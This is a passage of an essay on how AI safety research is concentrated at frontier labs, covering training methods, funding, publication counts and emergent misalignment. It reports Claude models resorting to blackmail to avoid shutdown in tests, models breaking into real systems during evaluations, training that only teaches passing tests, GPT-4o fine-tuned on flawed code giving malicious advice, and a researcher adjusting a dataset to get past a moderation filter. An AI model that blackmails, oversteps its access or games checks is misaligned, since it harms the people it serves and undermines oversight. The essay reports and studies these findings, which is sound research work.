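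The colleagues are another attraction. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who posts as evhub, adapted *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) from an internal document and thanked 19 people for comments and discussions, including Leike, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah and Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders. Few people at a university could get that much expert criticism from within their own institution. Jin and colleagues found that inventors produced more when their firm employed more inventors in the same technical field. Life scientists, however, seemed to gain little from being in the same place as a star.

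A researcher at a lab may also get to change how the company trains the models that millions of people use. Anthropic's work on blackmail is a good example.

### Teaching Claude to explain itself

In 2025 Anthropic published tests that put AI models from several companies into fictional dilemmas. In one, a model learns that it is about to be shut down and that the employee responsible is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to a summary of Anthropic's later research, *Teaching Claude why*.

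Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, blame a gap in training, because the vast majority of the examples that taught Claude 4 models to behave well were ordinary chats in which the model did not use software tools to act on its own. In tests like the blackmail scenario, the model seems to have treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AI characters in fiction often do. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

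The researchers trained Sonnet 4 further on several sets of examples. They then measured how often it misbehaved in three tests that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table gives the size of each set in tokens, the fragments of words that models read.

| Extra training | Size | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of a model resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
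| Similar examples in which the model also discusses its ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Examples of a model advising a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The first set helped little, even though every example showed the model doing the right thing in a situation much like the tests. To make the second set, the researchers told Claude to think carefully about honesty and rules when writing its answers, then deleted those instructions before using the answers for training. The model reached the same decisions as before but gave better reasons.

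The advice examples were the most efficient, even though the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to talk about it. Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

The advice training also improved the model's behaviour on a broader set of automated checks, but direct training on situations like the tests did not. Direct training is therefore risky, because a developer could believe that a model is safe when it has only learned to pass the tests.

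In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AI characters. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't written to deal with blackmail. The improvement lasted through a later stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well.

Anthropic has used these methods in every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5, and it reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has used blackmail in the tests. Those perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look, because Haiku 4.5 was trained on similar scenarios. The training data for later models may have included descriptions of the tests, which is why the researchers ran most of their experiments on older models. The tests were also designed partly to persuade. An Anthropic alignment researcher,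 quoted by Willison (2026), said that the blackmail exercise was meant to give policymakers something visceral, and a scenario chosen for its drama may not predict well how a model behaves in ordinary work.

Working at Anthropic helped the researchers because they could see what had gone into Claude's training, go back to an early version of the model and try again, and then put the successful methods into the next release. An academic with an open-weight model could have tested whether models learn better from reasons than from examples, but could not have discovered what was missing from Claude's training or fixed it. Kutasov and colleagues published the method in enough detail for others to try it, but warn that it may not work the same way on other companies' models.

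### How far the training reaches

Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team gave a less optimistic assessment. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that some kinds of training generalise much better than others, but said their methods would not be enough to align a frontier model. Their best results came from a few tests, mostly on small and medium-sized models. Lindsey was describing a year in which Claude models had misbehaved in situations that nobody had designed as tests of character.

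In July 2026, for instance, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models were running without their usual safeguards, and a mistake in the test set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor security and partly to the models' tendency towards motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. These models had probably received the improved training, so a perfect score on blackmail did not rule out serious misbehaviour elsewhere.

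Anthropic deserves some credit because the criticism of its alignment training came from its own staff and appeared on its own website. This is evidence that researchers at a lab can say unwelcome things in public.

Lindsey also said the interpretability team has changed its focus. It used to aim mainly for a complete account of how neural networks function, and now gives more attention to research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting bad intentions that a model doesn't write down. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in Smith and colleagues' *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Arthur Conmy, who co-signed that announcement, has since moved to Anthropic.

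The two teams may have reached the same conclusion independently because the evidence supported it. More capable models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes practical monitoring urgent. But fewer people are now able to find out whether the long-term approach would have worked in ten years. A university group could take up that approach if it had access to models large enough to be worth studying.

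### Shared views

*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) contains the most detailed criticism by a named former employee. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, trained models to use computers, later led a research infrastructure team, and left in the summer of 2026. Zarkesh thinks the company hires altruistic people and its leaders are sincere, but writes that when colleagues share your biases, "those biases become particularly hard to recognize". According to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), Zarkesh had compared Anthropic's culture to a hive mind while still working there.

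The argument is about incentives as well as personalities. Anthropic justifies building powerful models partly by saying that others would build them less carefully. That justification would weaken if its staff came to trust OpenAI more, so they have a reason to keep thinking badly of their competitors. The reason is especially strong for people who have built their lives around doing good. Zarkesh noticed this only after leaving and talking to hundreds of people elsewhere. Few people leave Anthropic, so few have had the same experience.

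This is one person's account, and Zarkesh did not work in alignment research. People who quit and then write about it are also likely to be more critical than those who stay. Staff do disagree about how hard alignment is. Hubinger thinks current models are fairly well aligned but is very worried about future ones. But people can disagree about the difficulty and still agree on the remedy, and hardly anyone who takes a job at Anthropic thinks the company shouldn't exist.

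Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, gives an outsider's version of this concern in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). He thinks Anthropic is a great company if the problems are hard but within reach of its approaches. If they are much harder than that, the outlook is, in his view, grim whoever is in charge.

Hiring can also turn independent observers into colleagues. Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of safety research, where he led a team that examined the beliefs behind its priorities. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was leaving to help design Claude's character and constitution. Work by Kutasov and colleagues suggests that this job could be very useful. He is still free to publish his views, and he wrote that he was speaking only for himself in the announcement. But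 he first showed it to the communications staff of both employers, which an unaffiliated critic would not have to do, and anything he now writes about Anthropic will be about his own employer.

### Commercial pressure and the race

Zarkesh's most serious charge is that Anthropic has sped up the development of dangerous AI. At first the company was unsure whether to make models more capable at all. It then decided to stay near the frontier without advancing it, and later came to see advancing it as desirable. Zarkesh says this pressured OpenAI and Google, and that Chinese companies benefited by training their models on Claude's outputs. Anthropic also dropped a promise to pause development unilaterally under certain conditions, a change Zarkesh attributes to competition.

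If Zarkesh is right, a safety researcher who joins Anthropic may contribute to the AI race as well as to safety. Research that makes models more reliable also makes them easier to sell, and the income pays for the next, more powerful model. The research could still do more good than harm, but counting only the useful safety results would miss that harm.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has long replied that the company set out to show that a careful developer can succeed commercially, so that others would have to compete on safety too (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He calls this a "race to the top". On this view, gathering safety researchers at a leading company helps because its competitors will copy what works. Zarkesh objects that a company that has alienated its competitors will find it hard to lead them by example.

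Amodei has also changed course somewhat. In the same essay, published in September, he argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. News coverage of his November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, focused on a delay at Anthropic itself (Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, was among the first reports). According to a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, the company put off training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. Amodei calls that very substantial in an industry where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart; six weeks would be half of a three-month lead.

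Eli Lifland, a critic at the nonprofit AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and an agreement with China. He doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligent AI, and wants companies to pause as soon as possible. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, although he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

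Zarkesh gives Anthropic a great deal of credit for the delay, for admitting outside evaluators and for moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety. The transfers concentrate safety research further, but they add people to the field and take them from capabilities work rather than from a university or nonprofit. They therefore avoid most of the losses that come with hiring a star from outside.

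### The arithmetic of breadth

The value of breadth depends on how likely each approach is to work and on whether they would all fail for the same reason. Suppose the field is pursuing ten approaches to alignment, each with a 10% chance of working, and that the success or failure of one has no bearing on the others. The chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

If everyone gathers at a lab that pursues only three approaches, each needs about a 30% chance to match that:

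1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%.

Concentration could plausibly achieve this, since each approach would have about three times as many people and better models to work with. If that tripled each approach's chance of success, the field would have lost nothing by giving up the other seven.

Now suppose the three approaches share an assumption, such as that good behaviour learned in training will carry over to much more capable models. If there is a 20% chance that the assumption is false, and all three fail if it is, the chance of success falls to

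0.8 × 0.66 ≈ 53%.

To get back to 65%, each approach would need about a 43% chance of working when the assumption is true. If all the approaches depend on the same assumption, the total chance of success can't exceed 80%, however many the lab adds.

This affects which project the field should add next. A fourth approach that rests on the same assumption and has a 30% chance of success would raise the total from 53% to about 61%. An approach that doesn't rest on that assumption would need only about a 17% chance to raise the total by the same amount. An outside project can therefore be worth supporting even if it looks much less promising than anything at the lab.

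But moving people to different employers would not be enough. If ten separate groups all relied on the same assumption, the chance of success would fall from 65% to about 52%, no better than for the lab's three approaches. A company can also assign a team to work on the possibility that its main plan is wrong.

Real research is also less like a lottery. Kutasov and colleagues found that their methods worked better together than separately, so several partial successes may add up to something useful. Researchers can also discover that an assumption is false and change direction. A lab that can study its own models closely may discover this sooner than anyone else, but whether it changes direction depends partly on how much it has already invested in the old plan.

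### Shares and the freedom to leave

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Many of its employees are about to become rich, but most holders cannot sell for up to 180 days, and the seven founders face restrictions lasting up to a year. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027.

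Researchers who leave keep the shares they already own, so the restriction on sales is not in itself a reason to stay. Shares they have yet to earn are a stronger reason. The restriction may still delay some departures, because a researcher who wants to start a nonprofit or take a large pay cut will probably wait until they have the cash.

After that, wealth could make the field less concentrated. A researcher with $5 million after tax could spend $200,000 a year for

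5,000,000 ÷ 200,000 = 25 years

without earning a salary or any return on the money. A nonprofit that could never match Anthropic's pay might then be able to hire that person. Some will prefer to stay, because they like the work or believe it is where they can do the most good, and money cannot buy a former employee access to unreleased models. The number of safety researchers who leave in the second half of 2027 should show how much of Anthropic's hold on its staff was financial.

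Safety researchers who leave Anthropic may keep some of their shares, so publishing evidence of a serious flaw in Claude could still cost them money. Selling the shares first would remove this conflict of interest.

### Where the donations might go

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a share-donation scheme. The company gives three shares for every one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for every one pledged by newer staff. A longer-serving employee who pledges $1 million in shares therefore directs $4 million to charity. Canelakes cites TechCrunch's estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion, which would bring in another $53 billion from the company at $95 a share. These gifts come at other shareholders' expense. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that Anthropic's figures for prospective investors included a non-cash charge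 for its charitable commitments.

The company has also put 5% of its shares into a fund for public benefit. The founders say they will give away 80% of their holdings, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but the prospectus calls those pledges "voluntary, revocable".

Much of this money will go to other causes, such as global health and animal welfare. But if 5% of the $76 billion from employee pledges and matching went to safety research, that would be $3.8 billion. The 2025 list counted about 1,100 people at safety organisations, including those in policy. Employing all of them would cost $330 million a year at an assumed $300,000 each, so $3.8 billion would fund them for more than 11 years.

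Some people in the field worry that the donors will favour the kind of work Anthropic does. The donors are likely to understand technical research best, to know and trust former colleagues, and to believe that making models safer is more useful than campaigning to stop companies from building them. They could neglect other approaches without anyone telling them to. A group that thinks Anthropic should shut down may find that few of the new donors agree with it. Charities hoping for gifts may also soften their criticism without being asked.

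Funding for safety research is already concentrated. More than half of the philanthropic money has come from a single source, so several hundred new donors could make the funding more varied even if they all worked for one company. They can also pay for things that a large foundation avoids, such as lobbying. But somebody has to find and assess good projects, and by one estimate only 30 to 60 people in the world do this seriously for AI safety. If the donors all rely on the same few advisers, or on each other, their giving will reflect a narrow set of opinions. Some donors may also put their money into donor-advised funds, which have no deadline for passing it on to charities.

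Gifts of shares create a further problem for organisations that evaluate Anthropic's models. A nonprofit expecting 100,000 shares would have seen their value fall from $9.7 million at the end of the first day of trading to $8.8 million two trading days later. Until it sold them, it would have a financial interest in the company it was evaluating. It could avoid this by refusing such gifts, or by asking donors to sell the shares and give the money through a fund that doesn't reveal their names. It would still know that much of its field's funding depended on Anthropic's success.

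## What the published record shows about who does safety research

Published papers list their authors' employers, so they offer a rough check on how much safety research comes from the labs. One 2026 count covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by the three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Its compilers used a language model to sort the papers by title and abstract into four classes: safety, reliability, ethics, and everything else. Only work on advanced models or misalignment counted as safety.

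The model classified 2,328 papers as safety research, or 4.2% of the total. There were nine in 2019 (0.3% of accepted papers), 101 in 2023 (1.5%) and 999 in 2026 (8.3%), even though NeurIPS had not yet taken place. Safety papers grew 111-fold over the period, while the conferences grew more than fourfold.

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) found almost the same growth in 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including several on language processing and ethics. Safety's share of these papers rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, while in the other count it rose from 0.7% to 6.1%. Both counts used DeepSeek models, so they may share some errors. When Silva had a different model repeat part of the work, the two models agreed 98% of the time on whether a paper was about safety or ethics at all, and 85% of the time on whether that was one of its main aims.

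The number of safety papers counted depends more on the definition of safety than on the choice of model. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* includes anything commonly linked to AI safety or security, and estimates about 45,000 such articles between 2018 and 2023. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counts work on safety and reliability, but only from eleven leading institutions.

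| Papers searched | Years | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three machine-learning conferences | 2019–2026 | 2,328 | 4.2% |
| Ten AI conferences | 2020–2025 | 2,182 | 3.1% |
| Generative AI papers from five companies and six universities | 2020–March 2025 | 1,178 | 12.5% |
| AI research worldwide with English abstracts | 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | about 2% |

### Leading a paper and joining one

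The three-conference count also included a search of the first page and acknowledgments of about 2,300 safety papers for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then checked each match. About 600 papers had a link to at least one name on the list.

MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, led the most papers (48), followed by Mila, an AI institute in Montreal (46), and Google DeepMind (42). The labs are ahead in the number of papers with any affiliated author, with 107 for Google DeepMind, 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic.

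The two rankings differ partly because lab researchers often advise or contribute to projects that other people lead. Google DeepMind staff worked on 65 papers that the company did not lead. The rules for deciding who led a paper also favoured other organisations over companies. A company got credit only if its own staff were the lead authors, but a fellowship got credit even if the authors only thanked it in the acknowledgments. Mila got credit for some papers that its members only coauthored or advised.

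By either measure, the labs account for a small share of the papers. Even if no paper had authors from two of the three labs, they would appear on only

107 + 74 + 51 = 232 papers,

or about 10% of those searched. The compilers think they missed about a tenth of affiliations, which would raise the figure to about 11%. The labs' share of safety researchers is probably higher, somewhere around 14% to 41% on the headcounts given earlier. One reason for the difference may be that people publish much less after moving to industry. Another is that the headcounts leave out many academics who publish on safety without belonging to a safety organisation.

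Those academics probably explain most of the growth too. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to an organisation on the list, compared with 150 of the 954 papers searched for 2026. Papers without a link rose from 4 to 804, so they made up

800 ÷ 945 ≈ 85%

of the increase. The list covers organisations that specialise in safety or fund it, so an ordinary computer science department with no such funding counts as outside. Many of these departments were already studying language models, and some safety research needs only a released model.

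Newcomers therefore kept arriving while the labs were hiring many of the field's best-known people. That is some evidence against the fear that concentration discourages others from entering, though more might have come without it. The counts don't measure how useful the new papers are. The compilers think the field now needs better and more varied research more than additional papers. Someone who had a language model summarise nearly 4,000 safety papers for a separate database concluded that many, perhaps most, had little substance.

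Funding is much more concentrated than authorship. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgments of 120 papers, and the next most common philanthropic funder appears in 10.

### People who connect the field

A few people can matter a lot to a field if they link groups that would otherwise have little contact. *What holds AI safety together?*, a study by social science PhD students at Columbia University, looks for such people in 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025. The papers have 1,815 authors from 363 institutions. The study ranks authors and institutions by centrality, a measure of how important each is to the connections in a network.

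For people, the students used betweenness centrality. To calculate it, one takes every pair of researchers, finds the shortest chain of coauthors between them, and counts how often a given person is a link in that chain. Suppose three lab researchers have all written papers with one another, and so have three university researchers. A seventh person has written with all six, and nobody else has worked across the two groups. The six form 15 pairs, and the seventh person connects the

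3 × 3 = 9

pairs that span the groups. None of the other six connects anyone.

The students scored institutions by eigenvector centrality. An institution scores highly if it collaborates a lot with other institutions that score highly. A lab whose staff write papers mostly with each other will therefore score low, however many they publish.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more papers in the sample than any other institution, but ranked well below the elite universities at the top of the list. Authors whose affiliations differed between papers made up less than 10% of all authors but more than 60% of those above the 75th percentile of betweenness. Most had changed jobs mid-career, and many had moved between universities and companies.

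Most authors probably have a betweenness of zero, so far fewer than a quarter of the 1,815 are above the 75th percentile. If a full quarter were, that would be about 450 people, and 60% of them would be 270, which is more than all the authors with several affiliations. An author with only one paper in the sample always scores zero, because all of that person's coauthors are linked to one another. An author generally needs at least two papers to show two affiliations, so some of the pattern follows from how the students defined the groups. A fairer test would compare authors who have several affiliations with others who also had at least two papers.

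If the finding holds up, hiring by labs may create some of the links between labs and universities, because recruits keep working with their old collaborators. Those links will fade unless recruits continue to write papers with people outside the lab or more researchers make the same move, so a field in which researchers join a lab and stay there could become less connected over time.

When the students asked for comments, several readers said the sample was too small. One pointed out that MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers, and that including similar programmes would bring the total to perhaps 400 or 500. Fellowships may also make universities look more central than they are, since fellows often list their university even if the project had a mentor from a lab. Another reader objected that the students had built the sample from reading lists and what prominent people in the field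 discuss, so the network shows who wrote the accepted classics rather than who does the research. The students replied that keyword searches would have their own distortions, but that they planned to try a larger sample.

A larger study found a similar dependence on a few people, in this case for links between AI safety and AI ethics research. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of coauthorship ties linked people in the same field. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected of the 4,564 authors, that figure rose to 90.7%, so the share of ties between the two fields fell from about 17% to 9%. Safety researchers seem to have limited contact with people who study discrimination or other present harms, wherever either group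 works.

### Collaboration between companies and universities

In *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) measured how often people at companies and universities write papers together. They collected about 127,000 AI papers posted on arXiv between 2021 and 2025 and used a language model to classify the authors' institutions. In most months, between 15% and 25% of papers had authors from both sectors.

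Large teams are more likely than small ones to include both kinds of author by chance. To allow for this, Maganur and Kejriwal divided the observed share of mixed papers by the share they would expect if authors teamed up at random. Suppose 80% of authors work at universities and 20% at companies, and every paper has five authors. The expected share of mixed papers is

1 − 0.8⁵ − 0.2⁵ ≈ 67%.

If the actual share is 20%, the index is

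0.20 ÷ 0.67 ≈ 0.3.

The monthly index was mostly between 0.23 and 0.37. The model could not classify more than a third of the papers from 2025, so Maganur and Kejriwal checked 50 unclassified papers from each year by hand and assigned the rest in the same proportions. That raised the index to between 0.33 and 0.47.

People mostly write with colleagues at their own institution, so a similar index for two neighbouring universities would probably also be well below 1, and a value below 1 does not by itself show a divide between companies and universities. The trend is more informative. With the unclassified papers assigned, mixed papers made up about 27% of the total in both 2021 and 2025, so collaboration between companies and universities has grown about as fast as AI research overall. These figures cover all AI research, and safety research may differ because so many lab staff mentor fellows.

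### What companies leave out

Strauss and colleagues compared the topics of papers from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with those of papers from universities including Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon. They divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a company with two of a paper's four authors got half. They had a language model sort the papers on safety and reliability into eight categories.

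The companies published mainly on alignment and on testing models, and most of this work dealt with models before release. Universities had come to do most of the research on bias and ethics. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the six universities.

To see how much research dealt with problems that arise once people use a model, Strauss and colleagues searched all the generative AI papers for words related to areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers contained any of them. Companies produced the equivalent of 9 papers on medical uses and 8 on misinformation, while the universities produced 53 on each.

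Companies did comparatively well on one subject, factual and coding errors. They published 24 papers on it, about 1.6% of their output, while the universities published 28, or 0.8% of theirs. Customers notice these errors, which fits the idea that labs readily work on safety problems that also make their products worse. The peer-reviewed version of the study, *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (2026), attributes the neglect of other problems that arise in use to both commercial pressure and concern about existential risk.

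The difference between 4% and 6% is small, though, and universities neglected these problems too. Across all institutions, Silva found that only 0.8% of safety papers used evidence from deployed systems and 0.4% audited a system. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers, and no safety paper named Black communities. This is partly because Silva's definitions put most work on social bias under ethics. But even when researchers found that safety measures such as toxicity filters harmed speakers of African American English, they called it an ethics problem.

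Access to data helps explain why so few people publish on problems that arise when people use AI models. Companies have records of this use, but publishing them could lead to lawsuits or bad publicity. Academics would publish such findings but rarely see the records. Moving more safety researchers into labs would give them access without necessarily making the results public. Strauss and colleagues recommend giving outside researchers protected access to the data instead. Their study's data end in March 2025, so it misses labs' more recent reports on how their models behave in use.

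### Safety's share of what labs publish

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026) covers 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 papers listed by Google DeepMind. A language model classified each as about safety or not, based on its title. Anthropic's safety share had fallen steadily, while OpenAI's had risen and Google DeepMind's had risen slightly. The margins of error for the three companies overlapped or nearly did.

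Readers found serious problems with the comparison. The count left out Anthropic's separate alignment website, where it publishes many of its safety results. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of research in other sciences, which lowers safety's share of its output even if its safety work doesn't change. Labs also don't publish most of their research on making language models more capable, so a comparison of published work can be badly misleading.

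Suppose a lab completes 100 projects in a year, 20 of them on safety. It publishes 15 of the safety projects and 15 of the others, so safety makes up half of its publications but only a fifth of its work. The next year it does the same research but publishes 30 of the other projects. Safety's share of publications falls to

15 ÷ (15 + 30) ≈ 33%,

although the lab has cut nothing. Anthropic's decline could have happened this way as it released more products, as the count's author acknowledges.

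### How to measure breadth

To measure breadth, the table gives the number of papers on selected topics in the three-conference count and in Silva's. "Red-teaming" means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, and "control" means preventing a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned.

| Topic | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 761 |
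| Alignment training | 457 | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 127 |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 422 |
| Safeguards | 199 | 124 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 113 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 11 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 14 |
| Control | 9 | 2 |
| Biological risk | 3 | 1 |
| All other topics | 166 | 209 |

The simplest measure, the share held by the three largest topics, is 61% in the first count and 72% in the second. But the result depends on how topics are defined. Red-teaming and adversarial robustness both involve attacks on models, and the boundary between them seems to differ between the two counts. Treating them as a single topic raises the shares to 73% and 78% and narrows the gap by more than half.

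A measure that uses every topic is the sum of squared shares, which Klinger and colleagues applied to AI research as a whole. For the three-conference count the sum is about 0.164. Dividing 1 by it gives the number of equally popular topics that would be just as concentrated:

1 ÷ 0.164 ≈ 6.1.

The compilers used 17 topics, but effort was about as concentrated as if researchers had spread it evenly over six. The same calculation for Silva's 19 topics gives the equivalent of 4.9 evenly studied topics.

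Neither measure considers how different the topics are from one another. Klinger and colleagues call this disparity, and one of their indexes captures it by multiplying the shares of each pair of topics by the distance between them. Suppose a field divides its papers equally between two closely related kinds of red-teaming, with a distance of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It scores

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025.

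If it divided them between red-teaming and the mathematical theory of agents, which are 0.9 apart, it would score 0.225. The score would still not show whether different approaches share an assumption and would fail together if it were wrong.

None of these figures shows whether concentration has narrowed the field. Most fields have a few popular topics, so six may be healthy. The field has clearly broadened in some ways, since dangerous-capability evaluations and research on scheming hardly existed in the early years. A better test would calculate the measures separately for each year, and for papers with and without lab authors. If the labs' papers covered a much narrower range of topics and made up a growing share of the field, that would support the critics. The data from the three-conference count are public, so someone could run this test now, at least for conference papers.

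### Work that never reaches a conference

Conference counts are a poor guide to some parts of safety research. The three conferences accept between 20% and 30% of submissions, and many safety researchers never submit their work to them. They post it on arXiv, present it at workshops, or publish it on a forum such as LessWrong, where colleagues can respond within hours. The counts also exclude labs' blog posts and reports on new models.

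Conference records may miss more of the work on some topics than on others. Control appears in only nine of 2,328 papers, which could mean that its researchers prefer to publish elsewhere or that few people study it. Searching beyond conferences finds more papers but can still miss many. When researchers used arXiv titles and company websites to list safety papers from the big labs, they missed about half of Google DeepMind's work on how models function internally, according to a reader who knew the area.

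Lists of published papers leave out work that stays inside a lab, such as failed experiments and undisclosed training methods. A lab that employs many safety researchers could therefore be pursuing far more approaches than appear in its papers, or far fewer. The lab could show which is true, without revealing any results, by publishing how many people and how much computing power it devotes to each line of safety research.

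## Emergent misalignment, a finding made outside the labs

One of the best-known alignment results of 2025 came from researchers outside the frontier labs. In February, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that a model they had trained to write insecure code also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called the effect emergent misalignment. Researchers at OpenAI and several universities soon began studying it too.

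### An accidental discovery

Evans had moved from Oxford to Berkeley in 2022 to start Truthful AI, the safety nonprofit where Betley also worked. Their teammate Anna Sztyber-Betley was at Warsaw University of Technology. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the team collected 6,000 requests for simple code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. Futurism reports that Claude had written the flawed answers. The team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on these examples and then asked it ordinary questions. When a user complained that she had had enough of her husband, the model suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze.

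The model gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. GPT-4o without the extra training almost never gave such answers.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Evans describes comparison models that the team also trained. A model trained on secure code showed no misalignment, and one trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a stated reason showed practically none. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause misalignment. The misaligned model seems to have responded to the fact that the assistant in its training examples was harming someone who trusted it. It still refused most harmful requests, so it had not simply lost its safeguards.

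Evans tentatively suggests that each training step that makes the flawed code more likely also makes the assistant slightly more malicious, because a malicious assistant would often put a security hole in a beginner's program and a helpful one rarely would. The model could instead learn to be malicious only when writing code, but no training example rewards it for staying helpful elsewhere.

The team was originally studying whether models can describe habits they picked up in training. OpenAI's moderation system at first rejected the file of insecure code. Betley deleted the most obvious examples, such as those with a variable called "evil_payload", and had GPT-4o rate how suspicious each of the rest looked. He then searched for the cut-off that would keep the most examples while still getting the file past the filter. The team later found that the effect is very weak with only 2,000 examples,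 so a slightly stricter filter might have hidden it.

Even then they could easily have missed it. The final version of one question that exposed the problem, asking for three thoughts about humans and AIs, draws a misaligned answer only about 5% of the time. Someone who asked it ten times would have had a

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

chance of seeing even one.

The computing cost was small. If each example came to 300 tokens and OpenAI charged $25 per million tokens, roughly its price for GPT-4o at the time, one training run cost

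6,000 × 300 × $25 ÷ 1,000,000 = $45.

The team trained many models and spent months on the work, so salaries must have made up most of the total cost. But they relied on a lab's product, GPT-4o, which showed the effect more strongly than any open model they tried and whose fine-tuning service let them test ideas quickly. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct showed the effect most clearly among the open-weight models.

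### What OpenAI's researchers could see

Four months later, a team at OpenAI examined GPT-4o's internals to find the cause. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) began by showing that the effect was not specific to insecure code. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions in each, and every set produced broad misalignment. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car-repair advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

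The team then used a sparse autoencoder, the tool OpenAI had earlier used to separate GPT-4's activity into millions of patterns, or features. They trained it on GPT-4o's activity as the model read some of its original training text, which gave them 2.1 million features. They picked out the 1,000 that had become most active after the bad training. When they artificially strengthened each of these in the original GPT-4o to see which made it misbehave, ten stood out.

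Wang and colleagues call the most powerful one the "toxic persona". It is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. This fits Evans's explanation. The model had apparently learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and the bad examples made it more likely to imitate one of the nastier ones.

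The toxic persona feature could also serve as a warning. It was already more active when 5% of the training data was bad, although the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. Misbehaviour appeared only when bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. Wang and colleagues also found the damage easy to undo. After 35 training steps on secure code, the insecure-code model's misalignment score fell to 0.1%.

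A paying OpenAI customer could have repeated the training on bad advice and the repair, provided the files passed moderation. The rest of the work required access that only the company had. Outsiders could not read GPT-4o's internal activity or obtain the text it had learned from. They could not use the version of GPT-4o without safety training, which became misaligned in the same way, showing that safety training was not the cause. They also could not read the full reasoning of o3-mini, another OpenAI model, which sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona after the researchers rewarded it for bad answers.

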